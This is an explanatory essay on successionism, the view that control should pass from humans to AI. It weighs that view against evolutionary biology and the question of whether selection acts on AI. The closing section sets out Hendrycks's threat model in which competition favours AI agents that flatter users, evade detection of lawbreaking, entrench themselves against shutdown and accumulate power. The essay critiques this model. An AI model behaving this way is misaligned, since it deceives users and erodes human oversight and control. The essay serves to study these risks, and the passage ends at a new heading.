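# Should competition decide whether control passes from humans to advanced AI?

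## The question and its history

Successionism is the view that control of the world, or existence itself, should, or may rightly, pass from humans to artificial intelligence. One of several arguments for it is based on evolution. Its proponents claim that competition shaped and improved living things, so if AI systems one day outcompete humans, humans have no good reason to resist. Opponents answer that human survival and self-government come first, regardless of who would win. The dispute is older than the computer, but for most of its history it had few practical consequences. Today people on both sides work at the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

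The evolutionary argument borrows two terms from biology. *Selection* is the process by which variants that copy or persist more become more common. When a patient takes an antibiotic, for example, most of the bacteria die, but the few that carry a resistance gene survive and divide, and soon nearly all the bacteria in the patient carry it. *Fitness* is how well a variant copies or persists in its environment, and the term implies no praise. The resistant strain is fitter inside that patient, but where nobody uses the drug, the ordinary strain may outcompete it because resistance often slows growth.

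Selection does not need genes. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, stresses that it needs only things that tend to cause similar things later, which covers customs and designs as well as bacteria. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit applies the idea to successionism itself in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. People who build AI while fearing what it may do live under strain, and Kulveit expects beliefs to spread among them that relieve it: that they are heroes, that history is on their side, that the future will be good. Such a belief can be very fit without being true. (It can also be true. Kulveit's account explains why people might hold the view, which leaves open whether they are right.)

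A *transfer of control* is a change after which AI systems, not humans, make the decisions that shape the future. Dean Ball of OpenAI gives an example in *The Silent Consensus* (2026). A company's AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the factories, all better than rivals whose human staff use AI as an aid. If human managers only slow the company down, they have a strong reason to leave the decisions to the AI. If the same thing happens in firm after firm, humans will no longer run the economy, even though nobody has seized power or lost an election.

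*Replacement* is a future in which humans are extinct but AI systems still exist, and the mines, power stations and data centres keep running.

### A forecast, a judgement and a rule

A supermarket chain wants to open across the road from a town's corner shop. One resident predicts that the chain will drive the shop out. Another says that if this happens, the chain was the better shop. A third says that the council should grant permission and let customers decide. The council could fully expect the chain to win and still refuse permission, or think the chain no better than the shop and still grant it, perhaps because it trusts shoppers more than its own taste.

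The case for standing aside if AI systems win has the same three parts: a forecast that competition will decide, a judgement that whoever wins deserves to, and a rule that we should let competition decide. Each needs its own support, because evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

People often conflate the forecast that humans will hand control to AI with the claim that they should. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, describes a fashionable idea in Silicon Valley as the belief that humanity "will, or should" hand control of its future to AI. Elon Musk also moved from forecast to recommendation in a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, which Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* summarised. Musk predicted that AI would exceed the combined intelligence of all humans in about five years and that humans would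 lose meaningful control in about ten, and he compared the gap to the one between people and chimpanzees. He also put the odds of AI contributing to human extinction at 10 to 20 percent. He argued that nobody can realistically stop the technology, so it is better to keep building and hope for abundance.

Besides the forecast, that conclusion requires a reason to think that building faster, or building at all, is better than the other options people still have. In its strictest form, the forecast would make the rule pointless, because if nothing anyone does can change the outcome, there is nothing to choose. People who urge others to let competition decide must therefore think that humans could still do something else. Later sections test each of the three claims separately, starting with the biology.

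### Losing control and ceasing to exist

Critics of successionism distinguish two kinds. *Control successionism* is the view that human decisions and judgements should not steer the future. In its mild forms, honest and tireless AI systems take over some of the government work that human bureaucracies now do. In its severe form, humans should not make choices about the future of the world, or even about the course of their own lives. *Experiential successionism* concerns who exists to have experiences. It holds that a universe with only AIs, and no humans or other organic life, could still be good, and perhaps better than any human future.

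Someone can hold either without the other. The columnist Ezra Klein, in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога* (a Bulgarian reprint of his 2026 essay for the *New York Times*), describes a bargain in which humans lose control and nothing else. Americans may press a red button that makes China the supreme power on Earth, so far ahead that Americans can barely follow developments at the frontier of science or politics. In return they get new medicines, cheap energy and lives of ease, but they can never undo the choice. Klein then asks the reader to put AI in China's place. Everybody survives this bargain, but many people would still refuse it. Conversely, a philosopher might grant that a universe of happy machines would have great value and still want humans to run this planet.

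Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer who had just moved to San Francisco, found the version in which humanity survives far more common there than the one in which it dies. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that an employee of a large AI laboratory told her he did not prefer permanent rule by a benevolent AI, but saw no way around it and thought it much better than everyone dying. This outlook, in which humanity lives on and entrusts its direction to AI, is called "handoverism." Teslo's evidence comes from three weeks of conversations, so it provides little evidence of how many people hold the view. But the employee's remark illustrates it well, because he predicts a handover and ranks it against other outcomes without quite claiming that it would be right.

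The two losses are conceptually distinct, though one may lead to the other. Ball admits that nobody knows what would happen once humans had given up control of the economy. Machines that valued people highly might make them rich, or people might matter less and less and have no way to change that. Once control has passed to AI systems, human survival depends on what they do, and a mistake about their character is hard to correct.

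Not every delegation to AI transfers control. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made this point in late 2026, after the news outlet Axios reported that rival executives were attacking a view common inside his company, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. In a reply quoted in *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he called turning governance over to AI a terrible idea and distinguished it from letting an AI drive a car or design a cancer drug. These examples are easy to classify. Ball's company is harder, because each step there is an ordinary delegation and only the steps together take humans out of charge.

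### From Butler to the "bootloader"

In June 1863 *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed "Darwin among the Machines" and signed "Cellarius". The writer, Samuel Butler, was a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. He applied the ideas of Darwin's *Origin of Species*, published in 1859, to levers, clocks and steam engines. He argued that the pocket watch had descended from bulkier clocks, and that people were breeding their own successors by improving their machines year after year. He expected humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He thought they might be quite comfortable, because the machines would depend on people for their upkeep, as people depend on livestock, and would have every reason to treat people kindly.

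Butler then changes direction and calls for immediate war to the death. Everyone who wishes the species well, he writes, should destroy machines of every sort, and if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. It is hard to say how much of this he meant, because he was a satirist and two years later he tried out a contrary idea in the same newspaper, that machines are extra limbs of the people who use them. He reworked the material in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Still, the letter shows that a person can accept some of the claims and reject others. Butler accepted the forecast without reservation and went a long way towards the judgement of worth, since his machines had none of the human vices, but he rejected the rule outright.

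Writers of the late twentieth century were friendlier to the prospect. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as our heirs by culture and design rather than by blood. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in a 1994 *Scientific American* article that robots would inherit the Earth, but that they would be our children. Minsky had in mind people who replace their own bodies and brains part by part, though the word "children" can also describe a separate race of machines.

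A quarrel at a birthday party for Musk in 2015 brought the question into the technology industry. Google co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, as the physicist Max Tegmark recalled in his book *Life 3.0* and Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* retells. Musk disagreed, and Page accused him of "speciesism", a term from animal ethics for an unjustified preference for one's own species, according to Sigal Samuel's Vox report *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). These are other people's accounts of a private conversation, and Page may have put it differently. If he did say "natural and desirable", he was claiming both that evolution leads to digital life and that it should.

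In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon started effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a movement whose members want to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. Verdon presents it as faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Vox quotes him as writing that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

In his 2024 essay *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch named the wider attitude "successionism", for lack of a better term, meaning the acceptance of machines as a successor species. Critch predicts that humans will go extinct through industry, as machines take over one part of the economy after another. He guesses that between 1 and 10 percent of people will be successionists who tolerate this and gain power from it, until they too are dead and AI systems have taken their place. In his sense, anyone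 who doesn't mind machines replacing humans is a successionist, with or without a theory of evolution or value.

### The debate in late 2026

By the time Samuel's report appeared in May 2026, people were organising events around this attitude. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, runs symposia on what he calls the "worthy successor", an AI so capable and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. One took place in a $30 million mansion in view of the Golden Gate Bridge, according to an article that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. Samuel attended another, at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, with employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI and people from think tanks that influence American AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human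 flourishing, and Faggella congratulated him on his courage in attending.

Faggella's definition concerns control, but over drinks some of his guests went further and discussed human survival. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be acceptable if no humans survived, because the human spirit would in some sense live on in AIs that had learned from human text. A biologist preferred a merger of humans with AI, and expected only a select group to make it through.

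Writers disagree about how widespread the view is. Samuel writes that it is not fringe and is becoming highly influential. Teslo, who lives among the people in question, thinks that outright successionism is neither popular nor common. The guest list of an invitation-only symposium cannot show how common the view is, and Critch's 1 to 10 percent was a guess about the future. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that some employees of leading laboratories hold the view and will say so anonymously.

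Musk has meanwhile moved a long way from the position he took against Page. In April 2025 he wrote that humanity increasingly looked like a "biological bootloader for digital superintelligence", a post that the Bulgarian newspaper Trud reproduced in *Мъск*. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. On 5 October 2026 he added that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The philosopher Émile Torres collected the reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the post to mean that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines, and Ball also read it as a claim about a successor species. Musk was making a forecast in the earlier post and judging the outcome a success in the later one, though in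 neither did he say outright that humans should disappear. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, had already concluded from a long interview that Musk no longer seemed much concerned whether humans survive, so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. Musk has also backed technology to strengthen human brains so that people keep some advantage, and he says that humans beside a superintelligence will be like pet Labradors, much as Butler compared them to dogs in 1863.

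Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the word "successionism" now misleads people because it brings to mind autonomous machines displacing humans as an invasive species displaces an island's animals. According to Torres, many influential people in Silicon Valley reject that future and instead want humans to merge with machines, or to upload their minds and live as software. Torres considers this another way for the biological species to go extinct. Its defenders may say that unmodified humans could live alongside the new kind, which Torres calls the "coexistence view", as opposed to the "replacement view". Torres finds coexistence implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to their successors and would keep using up resources.

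The objection has force because, if enhanced or uploaded people outcompeted everyone else, the rest of humanity would face much the same question as if machines had won from the start. It is less fair to Samuel's reporting, since she distinguishes the guests who wanted to upgrade the species from those who wanted to leave it behind. Torres also has to infer a good deal. Their examples include Amodei, who has written that digital minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits, but Torres concedes that he would probably never say in public that the species should die out. Predicting that a plan would end in extinction is a serious criticism of the plan, but it does not show that the planner wants extinction.

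The parties at the end of 2026 hold more than two positions. Faggella wants AI to become a successor that deserves the future, and Verdon wants to speed up its arrival. Hanson regards AIs as our descendants, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton holds that people should prepare for succession to AI without fear. As Teslo reads him, the blogger Scott Alexander would let a superintelligence arrange the world as it saw fit once people were satisfied that it was benevolent. Ball wants to keep human primacy, meaning that humans collectively remain the main decision-makers on Earth. Amodei wants democratic institutions to govern AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote in November that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. Mowshowitz believes that most of these leaders sincerely dislike a handover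 but have no workable plan to avoid one. The only alternative he knows of that would be less bad than a handover is not building superintelligent AI.

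## When competition improves a population and when it harms it

The evolutionary case for successionism starts from the biological claim that competition makes living things better. Darwin held something close to this, writing in the *Origin* that natural selection never produces anything injurious to the creature that has it. *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity* (Dieckmann and Ferrière, 2004) reports that ecologists had until recently largely expected evolution to make populations more secure, but that a decade of mathematical work had overturned this view. The claim is still provably true in one situation, which comes first here because the proof makes the exceptions easier to follow.

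### When average fitness must rise

Suppose a population contains several types, and type i makes up a share xᵢ of it. Let fᵢ be the fitness of that type, which here means its growth rate (births minus deaths per individual), and let f̄ be the average fitness of the whole population. The *replicator equation* gives the speed at which each share changes:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

A type that grows faster than average gains share in the population, and one that grows more slowly loses it. Suppose two strains of bacteria each make up half of a culture, and one grows at a rate of 2 per hour and the other at 1. The average is 1.5, so the fast strain's share at first rises at 0.5 × (2 − 1.5) = 0.25 per hour, and the slow strain's share falls at the same rate. Average fitness, which here is the average growth rate, therefore rises at 0.25 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.25.

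That 0.25 is also the variance in fitness (the average squared distance from the mean), since each strain lies 0.5 away from the mean. The match holds for any number of types as long as each one's fitness stays constant, as Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, shows:

df̄/dt = Σ fᵢ dxᵢ/dt = Σ xᵢfᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) = Σ xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)² = Var(f)

The third step works because deviations from an average add up to zero. A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness never falls, and it rises as long as some types are fitter than others. In the example, the rise slows to 0.09 when the fast strain makes up 90 percent of the culture, and it stops when the slow strain is gone.

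Selection alone can raise a population's average fitness only to that of the best type already in it. Any further rise requires new types, which come from mutation. But mutation can also lower average fitness, because copying errors can add unfit types faster than selection removes them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to AI systems that design their successors, shows that average fitness is sure to rise only if mutation is very rare.

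### What Fisher's theorem covers

The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection" in 1930. It states that an organism's fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness, the part of the variance that comes from inherited genes. A population's average fitness can't always rise, though some readers took the theorem to mean that it does, because no species can grow faster and faster forever. A species that lasts a million years must have an average growth rate of almost exactly zero over that time. Fisher knew this and supposed that the environment deteriorates about as fast as selection improves the organism.

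In 1972 George Price, an American who had taught himself population genetics in London, worked out what Fisher had probably meant. When fitnesses can change, the change in the average has two parts:

df̄/dt = Var(f) + Σ xᵢ dfᵢ/dt

The variance measures the effect the changing shares would have if each type's fitness stayed at its present value. The sum measures the effect of changes in the fitnesses themselves. On Price's reading, which Baez puts in this form, Fisher's theorem concerns only the variance. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) describes the variance as the change relative to a fixed frame of reference, the population's initial state. Read this way, the theorem holds very widely, but it no longer implies that a population improves, because the types' fitnesses may fall faster than the changing shares raise the average. Warren Ewens, a mathematical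 biologist who developed Price's reading, concluded that the theorem lacks the biological substance Fisher claimed for it.

Fisher attributed the deterioration to undirected changes in the organism or its surroundings. Dieckmann and Ferrière argue that he overlooked a more important cause, the changing make-up of the population. As a type spreads, its members meet fewer of the rivals they used to beat and more copies of themselves, so they may lose an advantage they had when they were rare.

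### When rivals are part of the environment

Biologists call selection *frequency-dependent* when a type's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. The prisoner's dilemma, from game theory, shows how much this can matter. Each individual meets a random partner and either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If these payoffs are growth rates and x is the share of defectors, a cooperator gets 3(1 − x) on average, a defector gets 5(1 − x) + x, and the population average is 3 − x − x².

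| Share of defectors | Cooperators' payoff | Defectors' payoff | Population average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
| 10% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 1.40 | 1.29 |
| 100% | none left | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Defectors always do better than the cooperators around them, so they spread until no cooperators remain. The average payoff falls from 2.99 to 1, leaving even the defectors worse off than the cooperators were at the start. Fisher's theorem, as Price read it, holds throughout this decline. With 1 percent defectors, the variance in payoffs raises the average at a rate of 0.039, but the spread of defectors reduces everyone's payoff, which lowers the average at a rate of 0.059. The average therefore falls at a rate of 0.020.

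Competition can drive a population to extinction, not just lower its average fitness, because the replicator equation depends only on differences in fitness. Suppose every individual also dies at a rate of 2. This lowers the fitness of cooperators and defectors equally, so defectors take over exactly as fast as before. But a population of only cooperators would grow at a rate of 3 − 2 = 1, while a population of only defectors would shrink at a rate of 1 until it died out. The population starts to shrink when defectors make up more than about 62 percent of it.

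All of this assumes that individuals meet at random. If relatives live close together, an individual might meet its own type with some fixed probability and a random partner the rest of the time. When that probability is above one half, cooperators do better than defectors however common the defectors are, and competition raises the average payoff to 3. The payoffs for each meeting are the same in both cases, so whether competition helps or harms the population depends only on who meets whom.

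Some contests have no lasting winner. The side-blotched lizard has three mating strategies, which Dieckmann and Ferrière compare to rock, paper and scissors. Territorial lizards do well where most others guard their mates, mate-guarders do well among "sneakers", and sneakers do well among territorial lizards. Each strategy, once common, favours the one that beats it, so the population cycles through all three and evolution maximises nothing. Competition among forest trees instead causes a steady loss. A taller tree gets more light and shades its neighbours, so average height rises over the generations, but every tree then puts energy into wood that could have gone into seeds. Dieckmann and Ferrière conclude that in realistic models evolution seldom maximises any fixed quantity. The lizards fit this claim, but not the stronger one that evolution usually does harm.

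### Hens, quail and bacteria

In 1982 the geneticist William Muir of Purdue University began to breed White Leghorn hens for life in shared cages, where hens with untrimmed beaks often kill one another. His 1996 paper *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* describes the method. He put all the daughters of one father in a cage together, then either bred from the whole family or rejected it. Between the second generation and the sixth, yearly mortality fell from 68 percent to 8.8 percent, almost the same as the 9.1 percent among unselected hens that lived alone.

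Eggs per hen housed, a count that includes hens that die during the year, rose from 91 to 237. The daily rate of laying rose much less, from 52 to 68 eggs per hundred hens, while average survival doubled from 169 days to 348. Most of the extra eggs therefore came from hens living longer.

Management speakers have made this experiment famous in a version that includes a second trial. Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016) describes a parallel trial in which Muir bred only from the most productive hen in each cage. The best layers turned out to be bullies, and a few generations later six of the nine hens in a cage were dead. In Purdue Alumnus' *Down with the Pecking Order*, Muir instead filled one cage with champion layers from other cages. Muir's own abstract mentions neither trial, only the group-selected line and the unselected control. Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion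 paper on the hens' behaviour, add a commercial strain as a third stock.

The story may come from that strain. Muir told Prosocial World that egg companies had begun testing birds in individual cages, and that one company was outraged when he showed its hens living together with their beaks intact. If the story does come from that strain, the deaths were seen in a comparison between his line and a commercial breed, which makes it hard to know how much of the difference was due to selection on individuals.

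*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an experiment in which researchers restricted the food of Japanese quail and selected the birds for weight at six weeks over 23 rounds. In one line, they considered only the effect of a bird's genes on its own weight. That line gained no weight, and its mortality rose. In the other line, they also counted the effect of a bird's genes on its companions, and weight rose by 0.52 grams a round, give or take 0.25. Selecting only for a bird's effect on its own weight had made the birds reduce their companions' weight, which cancelled any gain. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reviews older work on flour beetles that found a similar result. Selection among groups changed population size, while selection among individuals did not.

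Muir's cages still competed with one another for the right to breed. He thinks companies work in much the same way, and told Prosocial World that the only way to keep cooperation honest is a market where firms that cooperate badly fail. He was more cautious with Purdue Alumnus, saying he could speak only about genetics. But a breeder can enforce conditions that are rare in nature. According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, selection among groups works best when they are small, closely related and nearly closed to outsiders, and when failed groups leave no survivors to breed. Most biologists think this combination is too rare to explain much cooperation in the wild. Muir also recalls a pig company whose gentle, group-selected pigs did very well among their own kind, but whose new owners scrapped them because other pigs beat them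 up.

In the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, selfish variants can spread without a breeder selecting them. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body, where a small minority become hardy spores and many of the rest die. Some mutants, which biologists call cheaters, make few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with normal bacteria. In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, Fiegna and Velicer (2003) put cheaters and normal bacteria together through several rounds of starvation and regrowth. Some cheaters persisted, while others spread and drove themselves extinct, because as they became more common, each new mound had fewer of the normal cells they relied on to make spores. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, which discusses this and later experiments, reports that cheaters have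 caused population crashes and sometimes extinction.

Two years later, the same pair tested bacteria with no such defect. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, Fiegna and Velicer (2005) mixed nine natural strains from distant places, all competent spore-makers, in every possible pair. Most mixtures made fewer spores than expected because the strains harmed each other, and some populations died out. How the two strains reacted to being together mattered more to which one won than how well each did alone, which was a poor guide.

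### Selection that ends in extinction

In *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001) study how ordinary selection can leave a viable population unable to persist, which they term *evolutionary suicide*. In one of their models, which Dieckmann and Ferrière explain, animals differ in body size. A larger animal suffers less from competition with smaller ones, but beyond a certain size it has fewer young. The animals also breed poorly when they are scarce, perhaps because they cannot find mates. If N is the population density and b is fecundity, the birth rate per animal is bN/(1 + N). The death rate per animal is a fixed amount plus an amount that grows with crowding.

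Suppose deaths per animal are 1 + N. With b = 5, the population is stable at a density of about 2.6. As the animals become larger and less fertile, b falls and the stable density falls with it, reaching 1 at b = 4. If b falls any further, deaths exceed births at every density, so the population dies out instead of settling at a lower density.

Body size can keep increasing past the point where a population can sustain itself. An animal slightly larger than its neighbours wins more contests with them, and if contests matter enough, this advantage outweighs having fewer young. Near that point, a large mutant can live only among smaller animals that it can push aside. Its descendants multiply while the smaller animals are plentiful, replace them, and then cannot sustain a population of their own.

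Mats Gyllenberg, writing for general readers, calls the idea that evolution makes populations ever stronger "simply false". Models show that it has exceptions, but they don't establish how many wild species have died out this way. Something may stop the process before extinction. For example, a sexual population that runs short of inherited variation evolves more slowly as it nears extinction. Gyllenberg and Parvinen proved for a wide class of models that evolutionary suicide requires a sudden drop like the one at b = 4, but Boldin and Kisdi (2016), in *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation*, found an unstated assumption in the proof and a disease model in which a pathogen can evolve to extinction without such a drop. The most practical example is a fishing model that Dieckmann and Ferrière describe, in which fishers take a constant weight of fish each year, the fish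 evolve to mature younger and smaller, and the whole stock may eventually collapse.

### How competitors became parts

A body is a group of cells, so if selection among individuals can ruin a group, it is puzzling that bodies exist. *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a 1995 book by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, describes several points in the history of life when things that once reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of something larger. Separate genes joined into chromosomes. Bacteria that moved into other cells became mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Single cells formed animals and plants, and solitary insects formed colonies. Each time, selection among the parts could have destroyed the whole, and Maynard Smith and Szathmáry tried to explain why it did not.

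Genes and cells cooperate within an organism largely because something limits what each can gain by harming the rest. Genes on one chromosome are copied together, so none can easily multiply faster than the others. Most animals inherit mitochondria only from their mother, which keeps rival lines from competing inside the same cell. An animal usually grows from a single fertilised egg, so its cells carry nearly the same genes and have little to gain by competing. These limits sometimes fail, as in cancer, where a line of cells multiplies and harms the body. Until the patient dies, that line is very successful by the standard of the replicator equation.

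Selection can produce such restraints itself. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes laboratory work in which *Myxococcus* cooperators, constantly exploited by cheaters, evolved a way to suppress them, probably with an inhibiting chemical. Gregory Velicer, quoted by Infection Control Today, argues that cooperation and multicellular life need some mechanism of this kind to succeed. This supports defenders of competition, because a strain that controls its cheaters can outlast one that does not, just as Muir's peaceful cages beat the violent ones. But the benefit came from competition between groups while something limited competition within them, and unrestricted competition at every level would have left no groups to compete.

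### Whether evolution makes progress

Even if these transitions count as improvements, they may not belong to any general trend. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry themselves saw no theoretical reason and no good evidence to think that lineages generally become more complex. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould went further in *Full House* (1996). He compared life to a drunkard staggering at random between a wall and a gutter. The drunkard ends up in the gutter, though he has no tendency to move that way, because the wall blocks him on the other side. Life likewise began about as simple as it could be, so random change was bound to produce some more complex creatures, though bacteria remained by far the most common. Gould also argued that selection adapts organisms only to local conditions, which keep changing. The woolly mammoth, for example, was better suited to the cold than other elephants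 but was not better in general.

The biologist Richard Dawkins replied in a 1997 review of the book that Gould had chosen the wrong measure. Dawkins held that a lineage progresses when it gets cumulatively better at its own way of life. An eye is too intricate to arise in one step, so it must have come from a long series of improvements, each building on earlier ones. Predators and prey drive such improvements in each other, since faster gazelles lead to faster cheetahs and vice versa. He also thought that a few innovations, including chromosomes, sex and many-celled bodies, had made later evolution better at producing new forms.

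Gould was mainly describing the spread of complexity across all of life, and Dawkins the refinement of particular organs within a lineage, so both can be right. Dawkins better explains eyes, which the drunkard's walk would not build. But the kind of progress he describes has made gazelles superb runners without stopping them from being eaten. In *The Greatest Show on Earth* (2009), Dawkins imagines a forest whose trees have agreed to stay short. All of them would save the energy needed to grow tall trunks, but the agreement would not last because any tree that broke it would get more light. So Dawkins, who defended evolutionary progress against Gould, also accepts that it can leave every competitor worse off.

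### Better at what, and for whom

Competition reliably raises average fitness only when types differ in ways their offspring inherit, copying errors are few, and a type's success does not depend on which other types are present. Antibiotic resistance comes fairly close to meeting these conditions if the resistant cells mainly survive a poison and do not harm their neighbours. Competitors nearly always affect one another, and then much depends on who is harmed when one of them wins. If the harm falls on the winner or its close kin, as in Muir's family cages, competition can still improve the group. A tree that shades its neighbour harms the neighbour instead, and its own descendants are later shaded in the same way.

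People who say that competition produces better things need to say what they are measuring. Muir wanted eggs and surviving hens, and he got both because he chose his breeding stock by the performance of whole cages. In nature, nobody chooses the measure. Traits spread when they leave more copies of themselves, whether the trait is sharper eyes or a bacterium's ability to exploit other bacteria. The claim that this kind of fitness has any moral worth needs a separate argument.

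It also matters who benefits. In the culture of two strains, average fitness rose from 1.5 to 2, the clearest improvement in this body of theory, but no bacterium grew faster than before. The fast strain's growth rate stayed at 2, and the average rose only because the slow strain disappeared.

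## Whether selection acts on AI systems and what it favours

Selection does not need genes, so the mathematics that describes it in bacteria and hens might also apply to AI systems, depending on how people build, copy and discard them. Even if it applies, the case for letting competition decide holds only if the traits that spread are good ones, and a trait can spread by exploiting others as well as by helping them.

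### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions that together are enough for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (inheritance), and some variants must survive and reproduce more than others (differential spread). The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin later reworded the conditions so that they no longer mention bodies or behaviour. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks concludes that AI meets all three.

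AI models vary. Developers release models of different sizes, trained on different data, and customers adapt them further. Some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters (the numbers set by training) and change them. Batu El and James Zou made several variants of each of two such models for an experiment in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), described below. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so nearly every difference between two models exists because someone decided to change something. In living things, by contrast, new variation begins largely with copying errors, which occur in at most about one in every ten billion DNA letters per generation.

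AI models also inherit traits from earlier models. A company that wants its own version of a model usually makes small changes to the existing parameters. El and Zou left the original parameters alone and trained small add-ons, so their variants shared almost everything with the original model. Hendrycks points out that even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse the designs, datasets and training environments that worked before.

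Software can also inherit traits from its rivals. Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which shares its underlying technology with Google's Chrome, the browser that had overtaken Internet Explorer. Bacteria swap genes in a similar way, but most animals and plants get their traits almost entirely from their parents. Boudry and Friederich expect AI developers to borrow so much from one another that their systems' lines of descent will be hard to separate, and they think the theory of natural selection will then explain less.

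Finally, some models spread more than others. Customers pay for the ones that serve them well, developers improve those and withdraw the rest, and competitors imitate the successful ones. It is less clear what counts as an individual. A popular model may run as many copies at once. When its developer retires it, the copies disappear, but much of the design may carry over to the next version. A trait can therefore outlast the models that carry it, much as a gene outlives individual animals.

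Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. AI meets them, as do dogs, wheat and web browsers. The conditions don't specify where variation comes from or who or what decides which variants reproduce, so we cannot predict from them whether selection will produce a lapdog or a wolf. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree and compares populations on features such as how faithful the copying is and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than on luck. For AI, Boudry and Friederich think the most important feature is how far intelligent agents direct the process.

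### How selfish traits could spread

Hendrycks predicts that the most influential AI systems of the future will be selfish. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps an individual or its kin to propagate, often at the expense of others, whatever the individual intends. For example, a male lion often kills cubs that a rival has fathered, which lets him mate with their mother sooner. Genes that lead to such killing spread as a result, whether or not lions understand why.

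Hendrycks starts from competition between companies and armies. As AI agents get cheaper and better, he argues, organisations give them more work to keep up with rivals, and after months without a visible mistake they stop checking the results. Users set their agents different goals and limits. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous company only tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so Hendrycks expects it to do better in general. Companies with less successful agents then copy it.

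He applies the same reasoning to other traits:

- An agent that only seems useful may win customers as well as one that is useful, and it can seem useful by telling people what they want to hear.
- An agent that a business has woven into its daily operations is harder to switch off than one that stands apart, so it is more likely to survive.
- An agent that gathers money and influence can achieve more for its owner, who then has a reason to use it more widely.

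Once AI systems design their successors, a generation may last minutes, and the intentions of the original designers matter less and less. Careful developers could not prevent this by building considerate agents, because other developers would build less considerate ones that outcompete them. Animals do cooperate, mainly with relatives or with partners who can return a favour. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people from AI systems that surpass them at everything, since people would be no kin to such systems and would have little to offer them. (Copies of a single model, on the other hand, are closer than any siblings.)

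The argument explains how harmful traits could spread even if nobody wants them and no AI sets out to acquire them. Its weakest step is the claim that agents with more options will be more successful. Permission to break the law is an advantage only if the offence brings in more than the fines, lawsuits and lost customers cost. A scrupulous agent may do better where courts are strict and customers are well informed. Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is also very broad. He writes that when an AI automates a task and leaves someone without a job, this is often selfish behaviour without any intent. The same standard would make a combine harvester selfish if it replaced farm workers.

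Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that its makers could inspect and explain. In the 2010s AlphaZero learned chess by playing millions of games against itself. It could have beaten Deep Blue easily, but its reasoning was much harder to follow. Later systems learned still more by themselves and developed abilities that their makers had not anticipated. These examples support the claim that developers will give up understanding for performance. They do not show that the systems became more selfish, since AlphaZero is hard to understand but only plays board games.

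If Hendrycks is right, selection would act on AI, as successionists say it does, but it would favour deceit and the pursuit of power. He argues that this would be bad for the AI systems too, because they could end up in endless arms races that use up resources and leave them no better off, like trees that grow tall only because their neighbours do.

### Breeding and obedience

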